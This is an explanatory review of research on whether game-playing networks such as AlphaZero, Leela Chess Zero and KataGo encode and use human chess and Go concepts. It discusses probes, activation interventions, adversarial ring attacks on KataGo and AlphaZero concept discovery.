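Each network strongly prefers one move even though the alternatives are nearly as good, probably because training amplifies small differences. If one move looks slightly better, the search visits it more, and the policy network learns to copy those visits. In one run, the Berlin quickly became the preferred reply at around 100,000 steps, but two other runs settled on a different reply, so this can't be when AlphaZero learned the best one.

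The concepts were more consistent across training runs than the opening preferences were, since the plots for the second run the team probed closely matched those for the first. The order in which concepts appear is therefore probably a stable result of this training method at these settings, though a preference for a particular opening line may depend on the random start.

### Corner sequences and ladders in Go

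For Go, Silver and colleagues dated AlphaGo Zero's knowledge from its self-play games, without using probes. They counted in hours, over a run that lasted about 72 hours and 700,000 training steps:

| Hours | What the games showed |
|---|---|
| 3 | Play concentrates on capturing stones, as a human beginner's does |
| 10 | The favourite corner sequence is a weak one |
| 19 | Play shows the basics of keeping groups alive, influence and territory |
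| 36 | AlphaGo Zero is stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| 47 | The 3-3 invasion is the most common corner sequence |
| 70 | A balanced game with several fights ends in a half-point win |

AlphaGo Zero came to favour the 3-3 invasion only after it had become stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and it later found a new variation that it preferred. A sequence can therefore disappear from the program's games because the program has found something better, without the network having lost any knowledge.

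Silver and colleagues also recorded when five corner sequences common in professional play first appeared, counting rotations and reflections as the same sequence. First appearance is a weak criterion for learning, because AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in this run and a short sequence could turn up by accident long before the network preferred it at all.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, rebuilt AlphaZero's method for Go and trained the resulting program for 1.5 million steps. Its middle-game and endgame moves improved at nearly the same rate. One might expect it to learn the endgame first and work backwards, because the outside training signal is the final result of a game.

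The strength of ELF OpenGo's checkpoints also varied a good deal. A rating that compared all the checkpoints showed the program getting weaker between steps 300,000 and 400,000, while a rating based only on consecutive checkpoints did not show the decline. Dating when the program learned a concept from a single checkpoint could therefore be misleading. Silver and colleagues reported smooth progress for AlphaGo Zero, but that program adopted a new network only if it beat the current best in at least 55% of their games, a requirement that AlphaZero dropped.

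The clearest departure from the human order of learning is the ladder, a diagonal run of threats to capture. Ladders are among the first things people learn in Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only "much later in training", according to Silver and colleagues, who don't specify the hour.

Tian and colleagues found that the ELF OpenGo network learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them. An earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, but its estimate of its chances of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, which the team attributes to weaknesses such as ladders.

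Facebook AI (2019) explains that ladders depend more on anticipation than many other sequences do, and that human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead. They can do this because almost every move in a ladder is forced. Beginners learn to trace the diagonal across the board and check whether a stone stands in the way. AlphaGo Zero started without this rule, and its search had to follow a single line for dozens of moves to find out whether the ladder worked.

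## Whether the network uses the concepts it encodes

A probe could predict king safety well from one of AlphaZero's layers even if king safety doesn't affect AlphaZero's moves, because the later layers might not use that information. The network might not even compute king safety. An opponent whose pieces can reach many squares usually attacks more squares around the king too, so the probe could score well by tracking the opponent's mobility. Mobility would then be a confounder, a variable so closely correlated with the concept that the probe can use it instead.

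Testing the probe on new positions doesn't expose the confounder, because mobile pieces and attacks on the king occur together in those positions too. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Their regressions of AlphaZero's value output on human concepts have the same weakness. If the network's evaluation falls whenever Stockfish's king safety term falls, the cause could be anything that usually changes with that term.

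An encoded concept counts as used only if changing it inside the network changes the program's moves or evaluations.

### Changing one concept at a time

Researchers can test whether a concept affects the network's evaluation by changing it on the board and seeing how the network responds. Changing one concept can change others, though. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a rook attacking a queen that stands directly in front of its own king. To measure how much "can capture the queen" matters to the network, a researcher needs a similar position in which the rook can't capture the queen. But moving the queen out of the way puts the king in check, and removing the rook changes the material balance, so several concepts could be responsible for a change in the network's evaluation.

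The alternative is to leave the board alone and change the activations. A test of king safety might go like this:

1. Run the network on a position and record its evaluation and priors.
2. Shift the activations of one layer in the direction given by the probe's weights, until the probe's output indicates an exposed king.
3. Run the remaining layers on the shifted activations.
4. Check whether the evaluation falls and the priors move towards defensive moves.

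Even this doesn't rule out all confounders. If the probe really tracks the opponent's mobility, the shift could lower the evaluation because mobility matters. The network's response therefore has to be specific to the concept. For example, moves that shelter the king should become more probable, not just any moves that restrict the opponent's pieces.

McGrath and colleagues also warn that the shift may push the network "far off-distribution", into a state that no real position produces. For example, some activations might indicate an exposed king while the rest still indicate that no enemy piece is near it. The later layers never received that combination in training, so a changed move could be a malfunction. Researchers can reduce this risk by making small changes, by copying activations from another real position, and by checking that similar changes elsewhere in the network have less effect.

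### Behavioural tests in Hex

A simpler approach is to check whether a program plays the moves that a concept requires. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) did this with an AlphaZero program for Hex and compared the results with those from probes. Hex players try to connect opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. The simplest of the nine concepts studied is the bridge, in which two pieces of one colour can be connected through either of two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

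For each concept, the team generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and trained probes to tell them apart. As a control, they trained the same probes on boards whose cells they had rearranged in a fixed way, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns. They then built 100 boards per concept to test behaviour. In the bridge test, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the program loses unless it fills the other.

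By the end of training, the program could use all the connecting patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. In 25% of the tests, it wasted a move on one. The probes also detected dead cells less well than the connecting patterns. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program has little reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change who wins.

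Encoding a concept and using it were therefore somewhat correlated, but the study doesn't show that one caused the other. The team did not check whether the program misplayed the same boards on which it failed to encode the concept. They also acknowledge that the program could pass every test of a connecting pattern by following one general rule, to block a chain that is about to win.

A further problem is that this program's search found the concepts before its network encoded them. A program with search can therefore make the move a concept requires without using an encoding of that concept.

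### Amplifying concepts in AlphaZero

The team behind *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* changed AlphaZero's activations directly. They represented each concept as a vector $v$ in a layer's activations, using a method described later, and moved the activations $z$ towards it:

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

Here $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the size of the change, and $\beta$ scales the concept vector. The team found that $\beta = 0.01$ worked best overall.

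The researchers tested the method on the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles grouped by themes such as square vacancy, with 100 positions per theme and a list of accepted moves for each position. They counted how often the policy network's top-ranked move was on the list, with and without amplification, and did not use the search. They applied the amplification in two late layers that feed both of the network's outputs, and in a layer that belongs only to the policy output.

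Amplifying a concept could improve AlphaZero's performance on puzzles about that concept. The improvement was larger for concept vectors that had done better at separating positions with the concept from positions without it. The team reported the change relative to the original score, so going from 50 correct answers to 55 would count as a 10% improvement.

This is the most direct evidence that AlphaZero uses human chess concepts, because the change had the effect expected from the concept. But with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the formula also halves the original activations, and the vector it adds is only 1% as long as what remains. The shrinking alone might change the network's favourite move. It can't easily explain why better vectors gave larger gains, although the better and worse vectors also covered different themes and therefore different puzzles. Adding random vectors of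 the same length would be a cleaner comparison.

Amplification also can't show that AlphaZero relies on a concept in normal play. The network might respond to an artificially strengthened signal even if that signal is usually too weak to affect its play. To test for reliance, researchers have to disrupt the information already in the network and see whether it plays worse.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

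Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran tests of this kind on Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They used only the policy network, without search, to find out whether it calculates future moves or just recognises patterns in the current position.

One of their puzzles illustrates look-ahead. White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The square h4 matters to White's first move only because the rook will land there on the third move, counting both sides' moves. The researchers guessed that Leela stores information about a future move in the activations for the square where the piece will land.

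They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. To find positions that probably require look-ahead, they discarded every puzzle that a smaller Leela network could solve. They also discarded those the full network got wrong, since it might not represent the correct line in those positions. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

The main test is activation patching. For each puzzle, the team made a second version of the position with one small change, such as an added or missing piece. They picked changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the changed version. If Leela needed the replaced information, the probability $p$ of the correct move should fall. They measured this drop in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

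The researchers also blocked connections in Leela's attention heads, the parts of its layers that move information from one square to another. Each head has 4,096 entries, one for every pair of squares, that set how much information passes between them. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Other heads had connections that resembled the moves of a knight, bishop or rook.

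| Change to the network | Fall in log odds of the correct move | A 50% probability would become |
|---|---|---|
| Replace activations on the third move's landing square, layer 10 | 1.88 on average | 13% |
| Replace activations on the most influential of the other squares, layer 10 | 0.55 on average | 37% |
| Block the one entry in the layer 12 head that links the third move's landing square to the first's | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Below 18% |
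| Block information leaving the third move's landing square through heads for that type of piece | At least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles | 18% or less |

The "other squares" exclude the first move's landing square and the square the researchers changed, both of which would matter even without look-ahead.

These comparisons help with the problem of unnatural states, because general disruption would not produce the same pattern. Any replacement mixes two positions, but replacing the activations for the future move's square did a lot of damage, while replacing those for most other squares did little. Blocking the single entry in the layer 12 head also had a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 entries together.

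The team also trained a probe that identified which square the third move would land on with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Leela therefore encodes future moves, and the interventions show that it also uses them.

The result applies to a narrow set of positions. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects were weaker when the two moves landed on different squares. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

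### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Disturbing the fifth move's landing square had some effect in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect depended heavily on which moves shared a square. The seventh move seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead, since probes recovered it with low accuracy, though they did better than on a network with random weights.

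Cruz also tested whether Leela compares different lines, a question Jenner and colleagues had left open. He found 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Disturbing the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This is consistent with the network evaluating a first move partly by what it makes possible later.

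Cruz's probes could recover the opponent's moves, but disturbing the squares where those moves landed had no clear direct effect on Leela's choice unless one of the player's own moves landed there too. Leela may encode the opponent's reply without using it. But Jenner and colleagues, who saw the same result, point out that the test may be unable to detect this kind of use. If Leela fails to account for the opponent's best reply, it would rate its own first move no lower than before, so the probability of that move would not be expected to fall.

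Cruz says he can't determine whether Leela plans or does sophisticated pattern matching. The interventions show that information about a future move affects the present choice, but they don't show how the network arrived at that future move. It might have learned that certain arrangements of pieces usually lead to a rook move to h4. In that case, Leela would still be using an encoded future move, but the term "look-ahead" would overstate what it does.

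### Correct moves that Leela finds and then rejects

A network can use a concept and still select a move that goes against it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations from each of Leela's layers into its policy output. This shows which move the network would rank first if it stopped at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles.

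They repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found similar but somewhat smaller effects. In one forgotten mate in two, blocking the single entry in the layer 12 head reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead was therefore supporting the correct move, but something else in the network outweighed it.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a preference for safe moves. They measured it with four of Stockfish 8's terms, covering each side's king safety and each side's threats. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how much the moves it favoured would change a term $c$:

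$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s'_m) - c(s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability the layer gives to move $m$, $s$ is the current position and $s'_m$ is the position after $m$. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's king and reduced the opponent's threats.

The team then changed the activations in a late layer to reduce the network's tendency to limit the opponent's threats. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share Leela solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the best strength of the change, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before. The same change recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Random changes tested the same way helped much less.

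This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves affects Leela's choices, but weaker evidence that Leela uses an encoded concept of king safety or threats. The researchers looked for whatever change would make the network choose moves with a different effect on Stockfish's terms, so a change in playing style was almost guaranteed. They didn't look for activations that encode those terms and then alter them. They acknowledge that they don't know how Leela represents safety.

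In the general set, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones, so making Leela less cautious in almost any way might improve its score.

### Mate threats and other human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues inferred from their probe for mate threats that AlphaZero's network can look one move ahead. They suggest that training produced this ability by rewarding the policy network for matching the search, whose choices depend on what happens after each move.

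"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" examined the positions where its probe for Stockfish's total score made the largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search will play them out, but AlphaZero's network seems to account for them already.

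Both findings are consistent with one-move look-ahead, but they come from decoding alone. A network could recognise many mate threats from the arrangement of the pieces, such as a rook on an open file and a king trapped behind its own pawns, without representing the mating move. The team did not alter the relevant activations to see whether AlphaZero's choice changed. The interventions on Leela provide stronger evidence of look-ahead, but Leela's network has a different design, so they don't establish whether AlphaZero looks ahead.

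The evidence that these programs use the concepts they encode is therefore uneven:

| Concept | Program | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own future moves in tactical puzzles | Leela | Strong: disturbing them makes the correct move less likely, in three studies |
| Themes from the Strategic Test Suite | AlphaZero | Moderate: amplifying them can improve puzzle solving |
| King safety and threats | Leela | Causal evidence for a preference for safe moves, but not for an encoded concept |
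| Bridges and other connecting patterns | AlphaZero for Hex | Behavioural only |
| The opponent's future moves | Leela | Decoded, with no clear direct effect |
| Mate threats, and Stockfish's terms such as material and mobility | AlphaZero | Decoded only |

AlphaZero would lose if it gave its pieces away for nothing, so it must use material or something equivalent. The last row therefore doesn't mean that it ignores material. But nobody has shown that AlphaZero chooses its moves using the activations from which a probe recovers material.

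## Whether the network's concept is the same as the human one

A probe's score is an average over test positions, so it depends almost entirely on common kinds of positions. If two concepts agree on those and differ only on rare ones, a probe can score well without showing which concept the network encodes.

The bishop pair gives a simple example. A cruder concept, "at least two bishops", gives the same answer unless a player has promoted a pawn to a second bishop on the same colour of square. Suppose this happens in 3 of 30,000 test positions. One invented network encodes only the cruder concept, and its probe recovers that concept perfectly. Another encodes the real bishop pair, but its probe is wrong on 2% of positions of every kind:

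| | Network with "at least two bishops" | Network with the bishop pair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on 30,000 test positions | 29,997 | 29,400 |
| Probe score | 0.9998 | 0.96 |
| Correct answers on 1,000 positions with two bishops on one colour only | 0 | About 980 |

The wrong concept gets the higher probe score. A larger random sample wouldn't help, because it would contain the same tiny share of unusual positions. The last row does separate the concepts, but to produce it, a researcher has to think of the cruder concept and build positions where that concept fails.

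### Where the probe and Stockfish disagreed

McGrath and colleagues drew their test positions from random human games, which seldom contain such cases. They did, however, look for a pattern in the worst mistakes of the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. They examined the largest 0.05% of its squared errors, about 15 positions out of 30,000. These included the 12 positions mentioned earlier, in which White could capture Black's queen and the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did.

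The difference comes from how the two programs search. Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen, and White is about to recapture. Stockfish's evaluation function mostly counts the pieces on the board, so it puts White about nine pawns behind. This does no harm in a game, because Stockfish extends its search until the exchange is over before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's search has no such rule and may use the value network's estimate in the middle of the exchange. An estimate that put White a queen down would mislead the search, so training favours estimates that already account for the recapture.

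In many of the 12 positions, White could take Black's queen without giving up anything. Stockfish's function might score such a position as even just before White wins the queen.

The outliers could also be an artifact of the probe, since linear probes with a sparsity penalty tend to underestimate extreme scores, and a missing queen produces an extreme score. McGrath and colleagues have some evidence against this. They plotted the positions so that those with similar activations lay close together. The outliers clustered, but many other clusters of extreme scores contained no outliers. This was also the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, so they didn't choose it for its result. Twelve positions is still a small sample, and the finding would be stronger with a count of the positions in which White could take the queen and the probe made no large error.

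If the explanation is right, AlphaZero's concept of who is ahead differs from Stockfish's formula and is closer to the human concept. A chess player judging a position halfway through a queen exchange will count the recapture. So a probe can score badly because the formula is a poor version of the human concept, even if the network has a good version.

The probes predicted specific threats well, such as whether a side can capture the queen, but did worse on Stockfish's overall threats term. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may recognise the same threats as Stockfish but weigh them differently. They also allow that the network may spread the information over too many activations for a sparse probe to detect.

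### The vocabulary of Go commentators

Researchers can avoid imperfect formulas by taking their labels from what people write. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) did this for Go, using 9,524 full-board games from the Go Teaching Ladder, a service where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games. The reviews contain 458,182 comments on individual moves, with a median length of 14 words.

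The team took the 30 most common Go terms in these comments, along with 60 ordinary words as controls, and trained probes to predict from a position whether its comment used a given term. They also wrote rules that detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board.

They probed two networks. One learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, learned from self-play. They scored the probes by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random position whose comment uses the term above a random one whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

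| Word in the comment | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | An attack on a stone that has approached a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | A standard corner sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | A repeating capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | A threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | An enclosed empty point | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Force | To play a move that needs an immediate answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |
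| "Opponents" (control) | | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The Go terms were more predictable than the control words overall, and more predictable from the imitation network than from a copy with random weights. The rule-based patterns were much easier to predict, with average scores of 0.96 and 0.98 for the two networks, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms.

The probe for atari, where a group has a single liberty, has to predict whether a reviewer will mention it. Tomlin and colleagues note that reviewers often don't, because everyone can see it. The low score can't mean that the networks fail to recognise atari, since the imitation network's input already sorts stones by their number of liberties.

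High scores are hard to interpret too. "Opponents" isn't a Go concept, yet a probe predicted it from ELF OpenGo better than it predicted "ko". Tomlin and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the word and certain Go concepts. The scores for "pincer" and "joseki" may be inflated in a similar way. Reviewers presumably use both words mostly in the opening, so a probe could partly predict them from the number of stones on the board.

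The study shows that the positions in which people use a Go term have something in common inside the networks. Words that were easy to predict with one network were usually easy to predict with the other, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of scores. But ordinary teaching games can't show whether a network's version of "eye" covers the same cases as a player's.

### Ring-shaped groups

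The clearest evidence that a Go network's concept can differ from the human one comes from large groups of stones that form a ring. A group usually needs two eyes to be permanently safe from capture. If two opposing groups lack them and neither can escape, they race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually wins. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of how Leela Zero reads ladders, argues that such a network ought to have the concept of liberties for a group of any size and shape.

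Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a shape that KataGo misjudges. They trained an adversary, a program that learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary generally plays poorly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, which the adversary then captures in full.

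| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed above 99% for most of a typical game, and often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online server, and won even when he gave it a nine-stone handicap. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and two other programs. KataGo's weakness therefore lies in a kind of position that a person can recognise and set up, rather than in a single freak sequence of moves.

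Human players have little trouble defending against this attack. A person counting the liberties of a ring of stones goes around once and stops at the starting point. KataGo's developer suggests in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* that the network may have learned a counting rule that doesn't stop there. In his admittedly simplified account, the network starts anywhere on the group, follows its stones in every direction, and adds up eyes or liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly.

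A network could count the same liberties several times when stones form a ring. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has 2 liberties, and each of a network's 40 layers can pass a running count two points along the ring. The count could travel 80 points, or four times round, and the network would count 8 liberties instead of 2. If the group inside the ring has 6 liberties, the network would favour the ring in a race that the ring is about to lose.

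The developer estimates that a rule of this kind works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. The large rings that do occur are often alive anyway, so the network gains little in training from learning a better rule. He had earlier tested two independently trained programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, and found that they also had great difficulty with rings.

Wang and colleagues compared the activations in KataGo's network for a ring with those for a position in which one changed stone broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (grids holding one number per point of the board) differed strongly. In a later version of the network, training on ring positions had changed the same channels in a similar way. These channels therefore seem to be involved in the mistake, though the comparisons don't show that they count liberties.

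### Attempts to correct the mistake

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But researchers could retrain it to beat each new network, as Wang and colleagues and then Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, reported:

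| KataGo network | Retrained adversary's wins | KataGo's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |

Each row involves a different adversary, so the table doesn't measure whether KataGo got better or worse. The December 2023 network did better with more search. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary's win rate against it fell to 27% at 65,536 simulations.

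Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, KataGo learned to beat nearly every adversary it had trained against, but the last one still won 42% of games against the final network at 65,536 simulations. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended network, won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. All these adversaries used rings, but they differed in details that matter little to a human defender, such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it.

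The team then tested whether the short reach of convolutions was the cause. They trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which doesn't have that limit. The program reached roughly the level of top human players, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 simulations. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes the two designs. Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust than a convolutional one of similar size but still vulnerable.

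The May 2024 network is the newest version of KataGo in these tests. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed the attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of programs trained this way, but it relied on the earlier papers. KataGo has since added support for transformer networks, so the old win rates may not apply to its 2026 versions.

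### A flawed human concept or a different one

One could say either that KataGo has the human concept of a living group but makes mistakes when the group is a ring, or that it has a different concept, perhaps something like the developer's counting rule, which gives the human answer for almost every other shape.

Some of the evidence is consistent with KataGo having a flawed version of the human concept. KataGo loses less often when it searches more, and a small amount of training can stop a particular attack. Humans also learn rules that fail on ring-shaped groups. Beginners learn not to count a false eye, an enclosed point that the opponent can eventually force them to fill, but false eyes can keep a ring-shaped group alive. A player who gets this wrong can still have the concept of a living group.

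However, improvement with search is weak evidence about the network's concept, because looking ahead can correct a bad evaluation whatever caused it. The comparison with beginners is also limited. A player who sees the exception can usually work out why it holds, because the false-eye rule is only a shortcut for deciding whether the opponent can capture the stones. But KataGo still lost to new variations after training on ring positions for about 17 months.

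For living groups, a concept different from the human one explains the errors better than random mistakes do. Random mistakes would not depend so much on whether the ring is closed, and independently trained programs would be unlikely to share them. The developer's counting rule is less certain. It explains the errors well, but if it depends on convolutions, it can't explain why the vision transformer made them too.

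Researchers could test the counting rule by varying the number of liberties. In the invented case above, a ring with 2 liberties counts as having 8 and so seems to beat an inner group with 6. With only 1 liberty, the ring would count as having 4, and the network should correctly evaluate it as losing. If KataGo's evaluations switched where the rule predicts, that would be strong evidence that its concept differs from the human one. The rule would be wrong if KataGo's errors were unrelated to the count.

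Researchers could also try an intervention like the one used on Leela. They could set the suspect channels in layer 26 to the values they take when the ring is broken, and see whether KataGo stops overrating the ring while judging other groups as before. Another test would be to train the network on some ring shapes and test it on others, which it would handle if it had acquired the human concept. The nine rounds of training by Tseng and colleagues come closest to this test, and their network failed to handle new shapes.

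Most of the chess concepts found in AlphaZero have had no comparable test. Such a test is hard mainly because it needs positions on which the human concept and a plausible alternative disagree. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) automates a related search for chess models that learn from lists of moves. At each turn, an attacker picks the legal move that maximises the error of a probe for the positions of the pieces. A similar search could look for positions where a probe's estimate of king safety differs most from Stockfish's. Strong players would then have to judge whether the network or Stockfish's formula was wrong, because in the queen captures the formula was wrong.

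## Extracting chess concepts that human games lack, and teaching them to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that a researcher has thought of in advance. Lisa Schut and colleagues, mostly from DeepMind, searched AlphaZero's chess network for ideas that no player had thought of. They extracted candidate concepts from its activations without choosing any in advance, discarded those that human games seemed to contain already, and tried to teach some of the rest to four of the world's strongest players. All four then matched AlphaZero's moves more often than before.

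The team's preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, came out in October 2023 and gave the players' scores as percentages. In March 2025, the journal PNAS published a revised version under the title *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. It adds the underlying counts and a breakdown by concept, and describes the human experiment as only a "proof of concept".

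### Knowledge that only the machine has

Schut and colleagues write $M$ for all of a machine's knowledge and $H$ for all human knowledge. The probing studies examined the overlap, $M \cap H$. The set $H - M$ is the knowledge only humans have. The team wanted to extract $M - H$, the knowledge only the machine has, and gives AlphaGo's move 37 as the best-known example.

The team defines machine-only knowledge broadly. It lists three ways a program could outplay people: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or knowledge that people lack. It sets the first aside and counts the other two as superhuman knowledge, so a familiar idea that AlphaZero applies where no human would think of it qualifies as machine-only. Most of the study's examples are of this kind.

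The study defines a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means information that helps with some task and "unit" means that nothing irrelevant is left in it. Someone who understands the concept of a beak, for example, can use it to find the beak on a bird. This definition suggests testing a concept by teaching it to another person or program and checking whether the learner gets better at tasks it hasn't seen. The probing studies did not require a concept to be useful, so the number of pieces on dark squares would count as a concept under their definition even if it is useless to a player.

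The team represents each concept inside AlphaZero as a vector, a list with one weight for each activation in a layer. They acknowledge that this method, like a linear probe, can miss concepts that the network stores in more complicated ways.

The search covered only dynamic concepts, which show up over a sequence of positions. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) gives accelerating in a car as an example of a dynamic concept and being on a highway as an example of a static one. In chess, moving a group of pieces from one side of the board to the other is dynamic, while having the bishop pair is static.

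One of the study's examples shows such a manoeuvre. White's queen and rooks point at Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to c1, on White's back rank, and starts regrouping its pieces on the other wing. This takes several moves and relieves the pressure on Black's king, but according to the team it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

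### Comparing AlphaZero's chosen line with lines it rejected

The team first looked for positions that might require advanced knowledge. It searched 1,308 of AlphaZero's games and kept 3,974 positions in which the policy networks of two versions of the program preferred different moves. The weaker version, the checkpoint from step 512,000, was only 75 Elo points behind, so the stronger version would be expected to take about 61% of the points in a match between them.

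A concept that separates two such strong versions is probably complicated, because AlphaZero took more than half a million training steps to learn it. But people may already know it. For example, AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in training, although Go beginners know them.

AlphaZero then searched from each position, producing the line it would choose, with the best replies for both sides, and many other lines that it explored and rated lower. The choice between two almost equally good lines may be arbitrary, so the team ignored such pairs. In the preprint, they kept a pair only if the lines differed by at least 0.20 in the value estimate, 10% in visits, or both.

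The team assumes that AlphaZero chose its line for a reason, and that the reason leaves a trace in the activations. For layer $l$, it looks for the concept vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z^{+}_{t} \ge v^{\top} z^{-}_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

Here $z^{+}_{t}$ holds the layer's activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z^{-}_{t,j}$ holds those at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. $T$ is the length of the chosen line. $\tilde{T}$ is the latest branching point, usually five moves before the end, so that each rejected line has room to develop. The inequalities require the concept to be at least as strong throughout the chosen line as in the rejected ones. If AlphaZero chose its line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequalities are reversed.

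The quantity to minimise, $\lVert v \rVert_1$, is the same sum of weights that served as the probes' sparsity penalty, and minimising it is how the study makes sure that a concept contains nothing irrelevant. The effect is visible in an invented example, with three activations and lines of two moves:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
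| After move 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |

Suppose the chosen line has to score at least 1 higher than the rejected line after each move. The vector (0, 1, 1) meets this requirement, but its weights add up to 2. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) also meets it, with a total of only 0.5, so the optimisation returns that one. Some margin is necessary in practice because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy every inequality with the smallest possible total.

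Finding a solution is weak evidence of a meaningful concept, because layer 19 has 16,384 activations and one position's search supplies far fewer inequalities than that. The optimisation can therefore nearly always find a direction that separates two lines of play, even if they differ only by accident. The team says that many of its vectors represented known concepts or fitted only a single position, so the case for any particular concept depends on later tests.

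### Counting directions in AlphaZero's games and human games

To decide which layers to search, the team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games through the network, then compared the ranks of the activations the two sets produced. Rank is the number of independent directions in the activations, so an activation that always equals the sum of two others adds nothing to it.

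| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Highest possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

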